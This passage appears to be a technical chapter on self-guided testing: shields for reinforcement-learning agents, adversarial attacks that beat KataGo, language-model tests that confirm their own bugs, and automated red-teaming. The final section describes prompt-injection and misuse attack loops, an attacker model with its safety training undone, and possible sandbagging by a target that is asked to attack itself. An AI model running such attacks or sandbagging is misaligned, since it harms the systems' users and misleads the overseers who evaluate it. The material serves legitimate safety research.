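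*Automata learning* builds a separate model of the environment, a small state machine, from recorded sequences of actions and events such as "brake", "car ahead" and "collision". The state machine does not use the agent's latent states, and developers can inspect it and compute a shield from it. But they have to choose the events and provide a way to detect them. They also need records from other drivers or from deliberate exploration, because a state machine learned only from the agent's own records will lack hazards the agent never met.

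The original kind of shield uses a model written by people. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a tool that makes such shields easier to use by adding them to standard Python training programs. For every state and action, it calculates the chance of a violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. It blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold that the user sets.

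Pranger and Könighofer tested the tool in two small grids. In one, the agent could slip into lava. Shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% kept violations low, while an unshielded agent still fell into the lava late in training. In the other, an opponent tried to catch the agent. The shielded agent learned to reach the goal and avoid capture, but the unshielded one never learned to avoid the opponent reliably.

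The tool generates the environment model automatically for its own grid worlds. For any other environment, the user has to write the model, which can take considerable effort and expertise. The user can also forget to include a hazard, just as an agent's own model can lack a hazard the agent never encountered. The tool handles only small state spaces because it goes through the states one by one.

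An independent model also needs information about the agent's surroundings. TempestPy requires a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. In a simple grid, this function can read the agent's coordinates. In the van, it would have to recognise objects in camera images. If it used the van's own detector, any trailer the detector missed would also be missing from the model's state, even though the model treats trailers as dangerous. A separate detector or another kind of sensor would avoid this, but it would require more equipment and cause more false alarms.

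Whatever model the shield uses, developers can audit a random sample of the actions it approves, as they can with skipped test cases. They let the agent continue in a full simulator with the shield switched off and count the violations. If the world model misses a 14% chance of a crash in these situations, 31 runs give a 99% chance of seeing at least one crash, provided that the simulator includes the hazard.

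## Go programs: what self-play missed and a search against them found

A random audit finds only hazards that come up by chance, but an opponent in a game can deliberately create a situation that would otherwise almost never arise. Researchers did this to KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human, and found a mistake that a beginner could avoid.

### Self-play as a continuous self-test

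In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and a player captures an opposing group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, which learned by playing against itself. Its neural network has two main outputs. The *policy* gives each possible move a probability, and the *value* estimates the chance of winning. To choose a move, KataGo runs a *tree search*, which uses the policy to pick promising lines of play and the value to evaluate the positions they lead to. The number of positions it examines per move is its number of *visits*. Training adjusts the policy towards the moves the search favoured, and the value towards the results of the games.

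Every self-play game is therefore also a test. If KataGo rates a position as winning and then loses from it, training corrects the rating. The result doesn't depend on KataGo's judgment, because the rules of Go determine who won. But KataGo also guides the test, because it chooses the moves for both sides and so determines which positions are covered. If it wrongly rates a group of stones as safe, neither side has a reason to attack or defend the group, and the game may end without exposing the mistake. The same can happen when a language model learns to attack by playing against a copy of itself.

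In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested how close KataGo had come to such a strategy. By then KataGo had trained on about 57 million games, using the equivalent of at least 15,881 days on one V100 graphics processor. They trained an attacker program only to beat a fixed version of KataGo. Because an untrained attacker would lose every game and learn little, it first played early, weak versions of KataGo and then moved on to stronger ones.

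After only 20 GPU-days of training, the first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while some of the attacker's dead stones (stones that could not avoid capture) were still on the board. Those stones kept the area around them from counting as KataGo's territory. Human players would have removed them before counting. Lan, Zhang and colleagues objected in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) that this scoring was unrealistic, although KataGo had trained under these rules. Wang and colleagues blocked the strategy with a hand-written rule about passing and trained a new attacker, which found a more serious flaw.

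### A ring of stones that KataGo rates as safe

The new attacker first places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. The attacker then slowly encircles the ring from outside. Until late in the game, KataGo could easily save its stones, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker fills the last empty points and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo puts its chance of winning above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

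Wu suggested to Wang and colleagues that the network may count the empty points around a group by passing information from stone to stone. If the stones form a ring, the information would keep circulating, so the network would count the same points repeatedly and overestimate how much room the group has. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by changing a single stone to break the ring without affecting who was winning or which move was best. Many versions of KataGo rated the two boards very differently.

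| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attacker used 600 visits, and its training took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's. In more than 2,300 ordinary games against members of the public on an online server, the attacker's rank settled at about beginner level.

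Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of 132 games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still predicted KataGo's replies instead of theirs. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, did much better after learning the strategy from the game records and using it without computer help. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each, and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

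### Predicting KataGo's moves without trusting its evaluation

An ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent will find a good reply. That makes it bad at setting traps, because a good reply defeats most traps. When Wang and colleagues' attacker looks ahead, it instead draws KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy. For its own turns, it explores the move *c* with the highest

V(c) + α × p(c) × √(S − 1)/(1 + S(c)).

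Here *V(c)* is the average value of the positions explored after the move, *p(c)* is the probability that the attacker's policy gives the move, and α is a constant. *S* is the number of positions explored from the current one, and *S(c)* is the number explored after move *c*, leaving out unfinished positions where it is KataGo's turn. The first term favours moves that have worked well so far, and the second favours moves that the search has rarely tried. Both *V* and *p* come from the attacker's own network, which started with random weights and learned only from games against KataGo.

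Suppose the attacker can either start encircling a ring or play a sound ordinary move that gives it a 3% chance of winning. KataGo will ignore the encirclement 95% of the time, and the attacker then has a 90% chance of winning. If KataGo defends, the attacker's chance is 1%. But KataGo's value output puts the attacker's chance at only 0.5%, even when the ring is in serious danger.

| How the search predicts replies | Whose values it uses | Encircling move | Ordinary move |
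|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply | Attacker's | 1% | 3% |
| KataGo's policy | Attacker's | 86% | 3% |
| KataGo's policy | KataGo's | 0.5% | 3% |

Only the second search starts the encirclement. The first predicts a defence that KataGo rarely plays. The third correctly predicts that KataGo will not respond to the threat, but it relies on KataGo's evaluation, which rates the resulting position as hopeless for the attacker. The third search might still find a capture that is only a few moves away, because KataGo's estimate changes by then, but the encirclement took more than 100 moves in one game the team analysed.

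KataGo's policy is useful to the attacker even where it recommends terrible moves, because KataGo is likely to play them. A reckless agent's policy is useful in a shield for the same reason. But KataGo's value output estimates who will win, and when that estimate is wrong, a search that relies on it avoids the positions that would reveal the error.

### What changing the search revealed

Wang and colleagues tested the first half of this explanation by improving the attacker's predictions. The usual attacker predicts KataGo's replies from its policy alone, although KataGo also searches before it moves. A slower version simulates that search too. Against KataGo at 8 visits, this raised the early-passing attacker's win rate from 15% to 88%, but at 16 visits the rate was only 8%. An early version of the ring attacker also improved. The finished version did not, at least up to 128 visits, but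 it was already winning nearly every game.

The slower version might still help against stronger settings. In 50 games against KataGo at a million visits, the ring attacker lost nine, five of them after it had been winning. Simulating KataGo's search led it to the right move in all five positions. Ten simulated visits were enough for two of them, while the hardest needed 100,000. Raising the attacker's own visits above about 600 did not help.

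The team did not run the attack with KataGo's value output in place of the attacker's, so the second half of the explanation is an inference. The best evidence for it comes from 250 games between the early-passing attacker and KataGo without search. After its last move in each game, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only three games. On average, it predicted a win by 135 points one move before losing by 86. The mean squared errors near the end of the games correspond to a typical error of about 223 points for KataGo and about 2 for the attacker. The attacker's network is much smaller, with 6 blocks of layers to KataGo's 40, so its predictions were more accurate because of the games it had learned from.

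A poker experiment roughly shows what happens when a search uses the wrong values. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) compares a search that learns its own values with an older method whose fixed formula assumes that the opponent always matches a bet. Against an opponent that always matched, the older method won 99% of the maximum possible and the learned search won 69%. Against an opponent that moved at random, the older method won 65% and the learned search won 99%. The learned search also looks further ahead, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the values.

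Lan and colleagues added one or two pointless stones to positions from recorded games, then looked for blunders by Go programs, using KataGo's evaluation at 800 visits to decide what counted as a blunder. In more than half of 19 games, they found positions where KataGo at 50 visits went wrong. KataGo corrects these mistakes when it searches more. If both settings rate a doomed ring as safe, the method records no error. Lan and colleagues recognised that the 800-visit evaluation could contain the same mistake, so they gave KataGo the best move from the original position. That hint does not help if the 800-visit evaluation of the original position is also wrong.

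More search corrects some of KataGo's errors about rings. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits, and at 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, so KataGo's own play no longer determined all of its test cases. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against a new version that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

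*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others. Every attacker in the table had trained against the version it faced.

| Repair | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
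| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| New architecture (a different program) | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The added positions did make attacks harder. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the ring attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won only 27% when KataGo had 65,536 visits. In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and the rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents it from recapturing.

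For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The next attacker then changed the size or position of the ring, or the stones inside it. These changes barely matter to a human, but KataGo's defence did not carry over well. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the final KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the training had considerably increased the computation needed to beat KataGo.

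A low win rate can also mean that the attack is poor. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the versions they had trained against, but the attacker from round nine beat all of those versions. Timbers and colleagues had a similar problem in chess. Their attacker learned to beat an early version of a program but not later ones, and they suspected that it had never won a game against the later versions and so had no wins to learn from.

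For the third repair, Tseng and colleagues trained a *transformer*, a network in which every point on the board can exchange information with every other. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs use *convolutional* networks, which process the board through small local windows and might therefore lose track of a large ring. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an online discussion of the attack, mentions that larger windows had not helped. The transformer learned only from its own self-play games and reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, but after further training the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits.

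### What a different model would have to differ in

By then, people had used rings to beat at least six convolutional programs from different developers, and the transformer had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues concluded that self-play was the most likely remaining cause. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by the non-profit FAR.AI, adds that the game itself may encourage the mistake.

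In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks without self-play, using a million games between strong human players. In tests on 24 of the original attacker's games, an ordinary convolutional network had an "attack probability" of 70%, while a network that mixed convolutional and transformer blocks had one of 24%. The 70% figure suggests that a network can acquire the flaw without self-play, perhaps because rings are also rare in human games. The 24% figure is encouraging, but these were recorded games, and the original attacker had also done badly against Tseng and colleagues' transformer until they retrained the attacker.

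Go programs can share a flaw even when an attack built for one rarely beats the others. An attacker built for KataGo won only 2.5% to 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and the transformer, but those rates measure how well that particular attack carries over. Pelrine's wins against Leela Zero and the retrained attacker's results against the transformer revealed the shared flaw. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, rings are hard for the whole population of programs, so a tester who uses one program to check another may well get the same mistake from both.

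A second model is more likely to help if it has learned from different cases. The attacker's small network played ordinary Go very badly, but it evaluated the positions it had trained on far more accurately than KataGo did. Tseng and colleagues suggest training programs against a varied population of opponents to expose them to more kinds of positions, but they did not test whether this removes the flaw.

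## Code and tests written by the same language model

Developers now often have one language model write both a program and its tests. A test consists of an input and an expected result. The test has to state the correct result itself, whereas the rules determine who won a game of Go. A model that writes the whole test therefore guides the search for bugs through its choice of input and also decides which output counts as correct.

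The model can make the same mistake in the program and its test in two ways. It may misread the specification, the description of what the program should do, both times. Or it may see the faulty code when writing the test and assume the code's behaviour is intended. Hiding the code prevents only the second problem.

### A wrong program and a wrong test that agree

Suppose an online shop ships orders of 50 euros or more for free and charges 5 euros for smaller ones. A model writes a program that ships for free only above 50 euros, so the program is wrong for orders of exactly 50 euros. The model might then write any of these tests:

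| Test | On a correct program | On the faulty program | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40-euro order costs 5 euros to ship | Passes | Passes | Misses the fault |
| A 50-euro order ships free | Passes | Fails | Exposes the fault |
| A 50-euro order costs 5 euros to ship | Fails | Passes | Confirms the fault |
| A 40-euro order ships free | Fails | Fails | Raises a false alarm |

The developers have only the faulty program, so the test that confirms the fault looks like any other passing test. The model may have misinterpreted "50 euros or more" in both the code and the test, or it may have based the test on the "more than 50" in the code.

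An input *triggers* a fault if the faulty program gives a different output from a correct program. A test *detects* the fault if it fails on the faulty program and passes on a correct one. Here only an order of exactly 50 euros triggers the fault, and a test with that order detects it only if its expected result is correct.

### What happens when the model sees faulty code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five language models write Python programs for tasks from three standard collections. From the programs that gave wrong outputs, they dropped those that failed more than half of the collection's own tests and chose the hardest remaining fault for each task. Then they had the models write tests.

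The model's tests detected about 14% of the faults when the faulty program appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own answer, and about 25% when the model started fresh with only the task description.

Giving the models the description as well as the code barely helped. Tests written from the code alone detected 15.1 percentage points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone, and tests written from both detected 13.2 points fewer. The models seem to have relied mainly on the code when they had it. Even when they were asked to summarise the code first, reason step by step or question their own tests, their detection rate was still 13.4 to 15.5 points lower than with the description alone.

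The number of tests does not explain the gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it questioned its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, yet the smaller set detected more faults. Tests written from the description alone also often triggered fewer faults than the others, so they probably detected more because their expected results were better, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected results directly.

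Even tests written without access to the code missed three-quarters of the faults. That figure is weak evidence about generated code in general, because the study deliberately kept hard faults in tasks that the models had already got wrong.

The copying is easier to see when humans wrote the code, because the models have no earlier misreading of their own to repeat. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) used 318 Java methods with real bugs from open-source projects, each in a buggy and a fixed version. The study had eleven models write tests from each version and ran every test on both.

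| Version the model saw | Tests that confirm the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Fixed | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Seeing the buggy version made confirming tests about eight times as common and exposing tests about a third as common. Most tests neither confirmed nor exposed the bug. More than 90% of the tests that passed on the buggy version also passed on the fixed one.

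In one example, a method should treat two texts as equal if they contain the same characters, even if the program stores them in different formats. The buggy version treated two copies of "abc" as unequal when their formats differed. A model that saw this version wrote a test that expected "unequal", but when it saw the fixed version, it wrote a test that expected "equal".

The effect also appears in the probabilities that models assign to tests. DeepSeek-V3 scored confirming tests written by other developers' models, once after reading the buggy code and once after reading the fixed code. The average log probability per token (a word or part of a word) was −1.21 after the buggy code and −1.31 after the fixed code. Each token was therefore about 10% more likely on average after the buggy code, which makes a 100-token test about 22,000 times more likely.

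Better models may be more prone to writing tests that confirm bugs. Models with a higher share of bug-exposing tests when given fixed code also tended to have a higher share of bug-confirming tests when given buggy code, with a correlation of 0.72. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model that understands code better also reproduces its errors more faithfully. The models date from 2025, but this pattern gives no reason to expect newer ones to avoid the problem simply by understanding code better.

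### Code coverage and fault-triggering inputs

Developers often judge tests by *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. Tests can have full code coverage without covering every failure mode. In the shop example, tests with orders of 40 and 60 euros run every line and both branches but miss the fault.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) examined more than 100,000 tests for the same 318 methods. When the models had seen the fixed code, their tests' average branch coverage correlated strongly with how many bugs the tests detected (0.861), though this is based on only 13 data points, one for each model setting. When the models had seen the buggy code, the correlation was weak for every kind of code coverage.

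*Mutation testing* makes small changes to a program and counts how many of them the tests detect. It cannot fill the gap because it needs tests that pass on the original program, which excludes every test that exposes the bug.

A test suite can also trigger a fault without detecting it. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 73,785 faulty Python programs from the same five models used in the study of error propagation. They discarded nearly 60% of these because the faults were too easy to trigger, then kept the hardest fault from each model's attempts at each task, which left 6,066 faults. Test suites chosen for high code coverage or for success in mutation testing triggered about a third of these faults on average but detected only 1–2%.

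Hamidi and colleagues then kept the inputs that had triggered a fault and asked the models for the right result, giving them the task description but not the code. The rate for the best combination of model and task collection rose from 1% to 28.6%. For suites chosen by mutation testing, the median was about 7%.

For suites chosen by code coverage, the detection rates did not change at all. Hamidi and colleagues attribute this to the inputs staying the same, but detection also depends on the expected results, which did change. The result needs a better explanation before anyone relies on it.

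The suites triggered at most about 77% of the faults, so some faults were missed because no input triggered them. But the new tests also missed more than 60% of the faults that the suites had triggered. The models could not have copied those errors from the code when they wrote the new expected results, so the remaining explanations are that they misread the descriptions or made mistakes in working out the answers.

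### Why model errors cluster, and what that does to tests

If models tend to make the same few mistakes, tests built from model output should catch those mistakes and miss others. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* that such tests missed far more faults in human-written programs than in model-written ones. They also plotted the error patterns of wrong programs using principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few. The model errors clustered tightly, while the human errors were widely scattered.

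A model's tests can catch model-like errors well, even though the model is prone to the same errors, when a correct program supplies the expected results. Many coding benchmarks work this way, so the model's habits affect only the inputs, and the inputs a model tends to choose will often reach the faults common in model-written code. When models also wrote the expected results, their programs passed their own tests easily but did much worse on official tests from programming contests.

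A plot is not enough to determine how far the clustering extends to other models. But when coding agents repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment, most of their failing programs contained the same geometric error, which also suggests clustering.

Weak tests can make models look better than they are. Ma and colleagues took model-written solutions that had passed all the tests in LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode. The site found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

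Adding more tests of the same kind soon stops helping. Suppose that each test detects a fault with average probability *p*, and that the results of two tests have an average correlation of ρ. Ma and colleagues treat *n* such tests as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones,

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows. This gives an approximate upper bound on the detection rate:

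1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ).

With *p* = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1, even an unlimited number of tests is equivalent to only ten independent ones, and the bound is about 89%. Detection leveled off in the experiments. On one set of contest problems, 100 tests with random inputs detected about 83% of the wrong programs.

The formula is only a rough guide, because the average correlation can hide a small group of faults that every test misses. If the model's tests can never detect one fault in ten, and each test has an even chance of detecting any other fault, then *p* is 0.45 and ρ is 1/11. The formula then gives a bound of 99.9%, but the true limit is 90%.

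Ma and colleagues built SAGA to get more varied tests. It gives a model correct human solutions to a problem, along with failed attempts and their corrected versions. The model uses these to write scripts that generate difficult inputs, and a correct program computes the expected results. The table shows results for 270 recent contest problems with 50 tests each.

| Method | Wrong programs detected | Problems where the tests caught every known wrong program |
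|---|---|---|
| Model writes inputs and expected results (TestChain) | 68.3% | 11.9% |
| Random inputs, results from a correct program | 81.1% | 16.7% |
| SAGA | 90.6% | 32.6% |

SAGA learns from failed attempts similar to those used to evaluate it, which may inflate its score. When it learned only from correct solutions, it still detected 88.0% of wrong programs. But on two-thirds of the problems, at least one known wrong program passed all of SAGA's tests.

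### Writing tests without the code

Having the model write tests before it writes any code takes almost no extra effort. In a study by Konstantinou and colleagues, using a fresh conversation without the code raised detection from 14% to 25%. For existing software, though, the code may be the only description available. Zhao and colleagues, who studied buggy Java methods, therefore had the model read the code, describe what the method should do, and write tests from that description alone.

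| What the model saw when it wrote the tests | Tests that confirm the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Buggy code and description | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| Description only | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| Description only, written after a search for mistakes | 1.91% | 4.98% |
| Neither code nor description | 1.62% | 2.52% |

The model got the best results when it first looked for mistakes in the code, described the corrected behaviour, and then wrote tests without seeing the code. These tests exposed bugs in an average of 87 of the 318 methods, compared with 45 when the model worked from the buggy code. The description helped little if the model could still see the code while writing the tests, and looking for mistakes first brought almost no benefit in that case.

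One method inserted text into a web page without converting special characters, which can break the page or let an attacker add code to it. The ordinary description required the text to be converted before it was passed to the method, and the model wrote three tests that treated the buggy behavior as correct and none that exposed it. After a search for mistakes, the description required the method to do the conversion itself, and the model wrote five tests that exposed the bug. With this approach, however, the share of tests that failed on both the buggy and the fixed code rose from about 16% to 18%, because the model sometimes invented requirements.

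The descriptions can also reproduce the bug. In a manual check of 318 descriptions written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 48 contained the original bug, and 24 of these led to at least one confirming test. Another 198 described the correct behaviour, but only 80 of these led to a test that exposed the bug. Even with a correct description, the model has to choose an input that triggers the bug and work out the correct result.

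### Cross-checking many programs against many tests

Developers can also have a model write many programs and many tests, and keep those that agree. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, present a tool of this kind called ConVerTest. Both the programs and the tests come from the task description. The tool runs every program on every test, groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests, and gives each group the score

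number of tests passed × √(number of programs in the group).

The tool then uses a program from the top group to choose which tests to keep. Taherkhani and colleagues tried this with three models on two sets of programming tasks. Filtering raised the share of valid tests, meaning those that a correct program passes, from 51–77% to 84–91%, and it kept at least 89% of the valid tests.

The other 9–16% of the kept tests agree with the chosen program and fail on the correct one. The shop example shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model writes ten programs and seven of them charge for shipping a 50-euro order. It also writes eight tests that all ten programs pass, one test that expects the charge and one that expects free shipping. Each group passes nine tests, so the scores are

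9 × √7 ≈ 23.8 for the seven wrong programs, and

9 × √3 ≈ 15.6 for the three correct ones.

The tool picks a wrong program, keeps the wrong test and discards the test that would have exposed the error. Having the model write more programs would not help if about 70% of them still contained the mistake. The method treats programs and tests as independent, although the same model writes both.

Cross-checking works best against mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. In a sample of 100 invalid tests, 19 used a library function wrongly, an error that several programs are unlikely to share in the same form. 28 others expected behaviour that the description did not ask for, 27 got the logic or an edge case wrong, and 12 followed from an unclear or incomplete description. Every program and test is based on the same description, so errors caused by an unclear one seem more likely to recur.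 Using several different models should help only partly, because their programs also tend to fail together.

### Specifications and reference programs from outside the model

A person who knows what the shop wants can settle the question with one example, an order of exactly 50 euros that ships free. Any program that charges shipping on that order then fails the test, even if many other programs do the same. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) reports that writing a correct specification still requires a human, and warns that people easily mistake passing tests for proof that the code is correct.

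A rough specification can still be useful. Konstantinou and colleagues made the descriptions of beginner-level tasks vaguer in three ways, and tests written from them still detected 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests written with the code in view. However, a model can often guess the purpose of a beginner's exercise, and it may do less well with a vague description of a company's own shipping rules.

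A *reference program*, which developers already trust to be correct, can compute the expected result for any input. The studies of generated tests used such programs to count the faults that the tests missed. Developers may have one when they translate an old program into another language or replace a slow version with a faster one, but rarely when they write something new. If the same model writes the reference, the reference may contain the same misreading, and even a human-written reference can contain errors, as Hamidi and colleagues acknowledge. Developers with a correct reference must still choose which inputs to test. Ma and colleagues' tests used random inputs and took the expected results from a correct program, but still missed 19% of the wrong programs.

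## Red-teaming a language model with its own help

A language model that writes poor tests for its own code may still be good at provoking its own misbehaviour. *Red-teaming* means searching on purpose for inputs that make a system misbehave, and developers often give part of this work to the model they are testing or to a copy of it. The search runs in a loop:

1. A *proposer* writes an input.
2. The target model responds.
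3. A *judge* decides whether the response is a failure.
4. If the target behaved well, a *critic* works out why the attempt did not succeed.
5. The proposer uses this diagnosis to write the next input.

The proposer and the critic together act as the guide, and the judge gives the verdict. One model can fill all three roles, or several models can share them.

### The same model as attacker and target

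*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) introduced the first three steps. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, and Gopher also generated the questions. A smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots, classified the replies as offensive or not.

Half a million questions produced 18,444 offensive replies, or 3.7%. Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each offensive reply. The most successful version provoked offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's style kept the questions more varied but lowered the success rate.

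Perez and colleagues saw an advantage in using the target as its own attacker, because they expected the problems it had to overlap with those it could find. For example, the attacker generated a question asking for a specific organisation's email address, which the chatbot had memorised. But a subject that is rare in Gopher's training text will also be rare in the questions it generates, and a judge from the same family may not detect an offensive reply about it. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that bias in the attacker limits the variety of tests and that a flawed judge can miss whole failure modes.

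A comparison with human testers suggests that the model and the humans each miss some attacks. Of the 100 phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies, 37 did not appear in an existing collection of human attacks on chatbots. Questions that were themselves offensive made up 36% of the human testers' questions and at most 19% of the model's.

### Diagnosing a failed attempt and writing the next one

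Researchers later added the critic, usually without asking whether the same model should be both critic and proposer. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026) separated the two jobs in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*. They tested agents in simulated telecom, workflow, customer-management and coding systems against *direct misuse*, where the harmful request comes from the user, and *indirect prompt injection*, where it is in something the agent reads while doing an innocent task. The judge checked whether the harmful change had happened in the simulated system, so the verdict did not depend on the target's opinion.

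Each comparison used the same underlying model as target, critic and proposer, and changed only the session. The target's own session contains everything that happened during the failed attempt, while a separate session contains only what the testers pass on.

| Who diagnoses | Who proposes | Success, all tasks | Direct misuse | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 57.3% | 73.1% | 49.4% |
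| Target session | Separate session | 63.2% | 76.0% | 56.8% |
| Target session | Target session | 46.2% | 53.7% | 42.8% |

The target's own diagnosis helped more with injections, where it can be hard to tell from outside why an attempt failed. An agent may not have carried out a harmful instruction because it recognised the danger, or because a tool returned an error before it got that far. The final result looks the same in both cases, but each calls for a different next attempt.

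Part of the advantage comes from the reasoning the target wrote while it worked. Kang and colleagues removed only that reasoning from the session history and asked for a diagnosis again. For Claude Opus 4.7, the success rate of the attempts that followed fell from 42% to 25% in direct misuse and from 31% to 17% in injections. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 71% to 65% in direct misuse and from 82% to 67% in injections.

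The target was much worse at using its diagnosis. When its session also had to write the next attempt, the share of tasks with a refusal rose from 13.9% to 47.8%. The increase depended heavily on the software around the model. GPT-5.1 went from almost no refusals to 84% in the OpenClaw agent framework, but refused only 3.6% of tasks in OpenAI's own framework. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused at least 70% of tasks whichever session wrote the next attempt.

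Refusals explain only part of the drop. In OpenAI's framework, GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 85.5% to 60.6% in direct misuse and by 22 points in injections, far more than refusals on 3.6% of tasks could cause. Kang and colleagues call the remainder consistent with *sandbagging* (performing below one's ability), but they do not claim to know the model's motive. A simpler explanation may be that the separate session is better equipped, since it is set up for attacking and can keep a record of earlier attempts.

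A model also needs more than willingness to be a good attacker. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, tested a 14-billion-parameter model whose safety training they had undone. In conversations of up to five turns, it succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 52.5% of one set of harmful goals, compared with about 59% for the ordinary version. Training the model specifically to attack raised the success rate to 90%.

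Kang and colleagues report neither the number of attempts per task nor a margin of error, so their exact percentages need some caution. The largest change was in direct misuse of workflow systems, where self-diagnosis raised success from 44.4% to 66.7% and self-proposal lowered it to 22.2%. These percentages match 4/9, 6/9 and 2/9, so they may come from very few tasks.

A smaller repeat with GPT-5.5 supports the main recommendation. Combining the target's diagnosis with a separate proposer worked best in all four settings, 5.0 to 11.3 points ahead of the fully separate arrangement. Letting the target propose lowered the result by only 2.4 to 10.6 points and still beat the fully separate arrangement in three of the four settings. The weakness at proposing therefore varies between models.

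### When a low score measures the proposer

Testers usually read a low success rate as a sign that the target resists attacks. But suppose that the proposer makes a serious attempt with probability *a*, that the target gives way to a serious attempt with probability *v*, and that other attempts never work. The success rate per attempt is then

a × v.

If model A makes a serious attempt to write an attack 90% of the time, and 30% of those attacks succeed against it, it scores 27%. If model B makes a serious attempt 40% of the time, and 60% of its attacks succeed, it scores 24%. B looks slightly safer, although a determined outsider would succeed against it twice as often. Training B to refuse more requests to write attacks would lower its score further without making it harder to attack.

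Kang and colleagues make the same point more cautiously, saying that measured robustness may partly reflect the proposer's behaviour. Using the same outside proposer for every model under comparison removes much of the problem, and reporting the proposer's refusals shows how much of the search took place. Neither step detects low-effort attempts that look serious.

A separate session also doesn't fill gaps in what the model has learned. Kang and colleagues' outside proposer attacked more readily, but it was the same model as the target, so it would also fail to recognize any kind of dangerous input that the target had not learned to recognize.

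### GPT-Red: one attacker against many defenders

A developer can avoid the target's reluctance by training a separate attacker. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI did this on a large scale. GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned by playing against a group of defender models, using about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. Each round has five steps:

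1. The training program picks an ordinary task, a defender and a harmful outcome, such as deleting a directory.
2. GPT-Red may change something the defender will read, such as a web page or a file, and tries out drafts on the defender.
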